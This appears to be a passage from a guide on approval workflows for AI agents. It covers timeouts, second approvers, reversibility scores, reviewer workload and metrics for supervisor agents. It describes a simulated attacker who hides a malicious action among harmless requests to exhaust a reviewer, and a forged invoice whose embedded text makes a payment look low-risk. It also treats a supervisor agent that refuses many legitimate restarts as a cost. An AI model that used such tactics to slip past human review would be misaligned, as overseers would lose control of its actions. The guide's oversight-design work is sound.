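A second approver helps most when their absences are unrelated to the first approver's. If each misses one request in ten, both will then miss the same request one time in a hundred. At 02:00, two people in the same city are probably both asleep, so the second approver should be on call or in another time zone.

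Waking people is also expensive. Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs $20 for read-only work and $220 in financial operations. It isn't worth paying $220 for a review to avoid a delay that costs $20, however good the reviewer is, so the sequence contacts a second approver only when waiting would cost a lot.

At 02:10, the supervisor agent can check the account number, reserve the funds and draft the payment for the director to release with one tap. If this saves $5 of work in the morning, it easily covers the ten-cent review. The company doesn't need to estimate *p* or *H*, because no payment leaves without a person's approval.

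The same idea works for other actions. Xu and colleagues score how hard actions are to reverse, from 0 to 1:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading data | 0 |
| Changing a file that has a saved history | 0.10 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Making a committed payment | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

These scores are the researchers' defaults, and a company with good backups would change some of them. A supervisor agent can often replace an action with one lower on the list, for example by moving old files to a recovery folder instead of erasing them. The harness still has to notify the working agent of the replacement.

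Each stage needs a time limit, and so does the whole sequence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* limits a backup AI provider to the time and attempts that remain when it takes over. Applying this rule to approvals would prevent the overall time limit from restarting with each new reviewer.

A held request can also end early because the facts have changed. In Fatmi's system, a paused action can be resolved by a person's answer, a timeout or new information. If a colleague pays Hallam Supplies by hand at 07:00, the harness can close the held payment before the director reviews it.

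### Four requests at 02:00

The right sequence depends mostly on whether the company can undo the action and what it costs to wait.

| Request | Can the company undo it? | Cost of waiting | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a test server | Yes, though work in progress may be lost | Moderate | The supervisor agent may approve |
| Pay a $5,000 invoice that can wait | Rarely | Low | Hard block, or a draft for the morning |
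| Pay a $5,000 invoice before supplies stop at 06:00 | Rarely | High | Phone a second approver, then reject |
| Disconnect a server that is leaking data | Mostly, though lost sales don't come back | Very high, and rising | Disconnect at once under a permission granted in advance |

For the test server, suppose a missed restart wastes $50 of overnight testing. A wrong restart destroys $200 of a colleague's work, and 5% of requests are wrong. The average cost per request is then:

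| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Hard block | $47.50 |
| Supervisor review, vague instructions | $23.08 |
| No approval gate | $10.00 |
| Supervisor review, limits stated | $1.85 |

A supervisor agent that hasn't been told whose servers it may restart is worse than no approval gate, because it refuses so many good restarts. With clear limits, it is by far the cheapest choice. If writing those limits is too much trouble, the company should consider letting restarts run and notifying an engineer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a "notify" tier for this, in which medium-risk actions go ahead and an operator is aware of them.

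Anthropic describes a customer, Nuro, that uses an AI reviewer for similar overnight work, in which research agents try to improve test scores. A bad approval can still do damage during the night, but engineers review the main product, the finished code changes, in the morning.

For the $5,000 invoice that can wait, a hard block or a draft is the better choice. If supplies stop at 06:00, the delay might cost several thousand dollars, so a $220 phone call is worthwhile. If nobody answers, then by the formula, letting the supervisor agent pay may be the better choice. The company could allow this if it has decided in writing beforehand to do so, but only under a cap and for a few named vendors with registered accounts. Without such a decision, the harness should reject the payment.

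Suppose the leak would cost the company $50,000 over the six hours until morning, or about $700 for every five minutes of waiting. Disconnecting the server for half an hour would take the web shop offline and cost about $420. Even if one alarm in five is false, it is cheaper to let the security agent disconnect the server for 30 minutes and phone someone during that time than to wait. If nobody answers by 02:30, the server should stay disconnected, because reconnecting it could restart the leak.

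Ordinary software should use fixed rules to determine which row of the table a request belongs to. The rules can use the type of action, the amount, the time of day and any recent anomalies. A language model can suggest a risk level, but it shouldn't make the final decision. AWS warns against leaving this to a model that reads the same untrusted material as the request, because a forged invoice could include text that makes the payment look low-risk.

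### How many requests can people handle?

Some requests time out even when the reviewer is at work. A director who has an hour a day for approvals and needs three minutes for each can review 20 requests a day. If 30 arrive, the director must either spend two minutes on each or let ten expire. Neither fallback solves this, because the company requires more review time than the director has.

Spending longer on one request also delays the others, and *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay among the drawbacks of reviewing. Suppose one reviewer gets ten requests an hour at random times and spends an average of four minutes on each. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about eight minutes before a review starts. If the average review takes five minutes instead, the wait rises to 25 minutes. With a five-minute timeout, many requests would then expire during the working day.

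Too many requests also make people less careful. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a fixed number of requests and then gets worse with each further request, until only 20% of judgments are reliable. An automatic guard decided which of the 125 actions to send to the reviewer and let the others run.

| Requests the reviewer can handle well | Dangerous actions that ran when the guard sent everything | Dangerous actions that ran at the best setting | Share sent at the best setting |
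|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

Sending fewer requests to the reviewer made the simulated system safer, even though the guard let some dangerous actions through. This follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan calls it a modelling result, not a finding about people. The percentages are high because Turan chose unusually hard cases. The general pattern is still believable, because Anthropic's testers also became less careful as their sessions went on.

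Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless requests. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless requests succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless requests. Sending fewer routine actions left the reviewer with more spare capacity, but an attacker could still exhaust it with enough requests.

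Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, set separately for each risk level and period. The limit has to cover flags and held requests as well as new requests, since the same person usually deals with all of them. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. People should review actions that are irreversible or new, or that affect someone outside the company.

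The company can check this limit before it turns on supervisor review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises converting a reviewer's percentages into the number of cases people will get. If 4,000 requests a month time out and the supervisor agent holds 10% of them, the director gets 400 extra cases a month, or about 20 per working day, which would fill the hour set aside for approvals. So each held request should be quick to understand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including what is at stake, the evidence, the options, why the software couldn't decide, and what is on hold in the meantime.

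Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, cancelling its access to a tool, and rolling back actions that haven't taken full effect. An on-call accountant who finds a forged invoice at 02:20 should be able to stop the finance agent's other payments too.

### What to measure

The assumed numbers become more useful as the company replaces them with its own.

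| Measure | How to get it | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout rate | Count unanswered requests by hour, approver and type | It rises after supervisor review starts |
| Late refusals | Count the supervisor agent's approvals that a person later refuses | They include large or irreversible actions |
| Late approvals | Count the blocked requests that a person later approves | Nearly all requests of one type end this way |
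| Planted bad requests | Send harmless test cases to people and to the supervisor agent | The catch rate falls when the queue is long |
| Uncleared flags | Count them and record the age of the oldest | The oldest is more than a week old |
| Review time | Record how long the reviewer had the request open | Most approvals take a few seconds |

Late answers that contradict the fallback are especially useful because they show where each policy went wrong. A late refusal shows that the supervisor agent approved a payment it should have refused, while a late approval shows that a hard block delayed a good action. If the director later approves every blocked restart, for example, restarts probably need a different rule. But people answer only some requests after the timeout, and the ones they choose may be unusual, so the director should also judge a random sample of all timed-out requests.

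If that sample contains *n* requests and none are bad, the true share, *p*, could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To be confident that *p* is below the 1.8% break-even point for a $10,000 loss, the director would need to check about 170 timed-out requests and find no bad ones, which would take more than three months at 50 a month. A hard block is safer during that time because its cost hardly depends on *p*.

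Planted requests measure the miss rate more quickly because the company knows the right answer. Reid and colleagues also suggest reusing real past cases. Reviewers first judge these cases with plenty of time, and the company then compares the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. A large gap means reviewers know how to spot the problem but are too busy to do it.

Trębacz and colleagues track how often Auto-review approves and refuses actions, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it, and which commands it often reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing the AI reviewer's verdicts with people's separately for each risk level and reviewer version. Otherwise, agreement on hundreds of $40 subscriptions could hide disagreement about the few large transfers.

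A company that saves the evidence and the supervisor agent's confidence for each request can test a new threshold without rerunning the agents. *READY or Not* (2026) does this with saved runs from a clinical audit. It warns that changing the threshold also changes which cases people get. If the supervisor agent sends them only the hardest cases, they may be right less often.

The harness can act on some of these measures automatically. For example, if any flag is uncleared after a week, the harness can remove the supervisor agent's power to approve actions and return to a hard block until somebody has checked the backlog.
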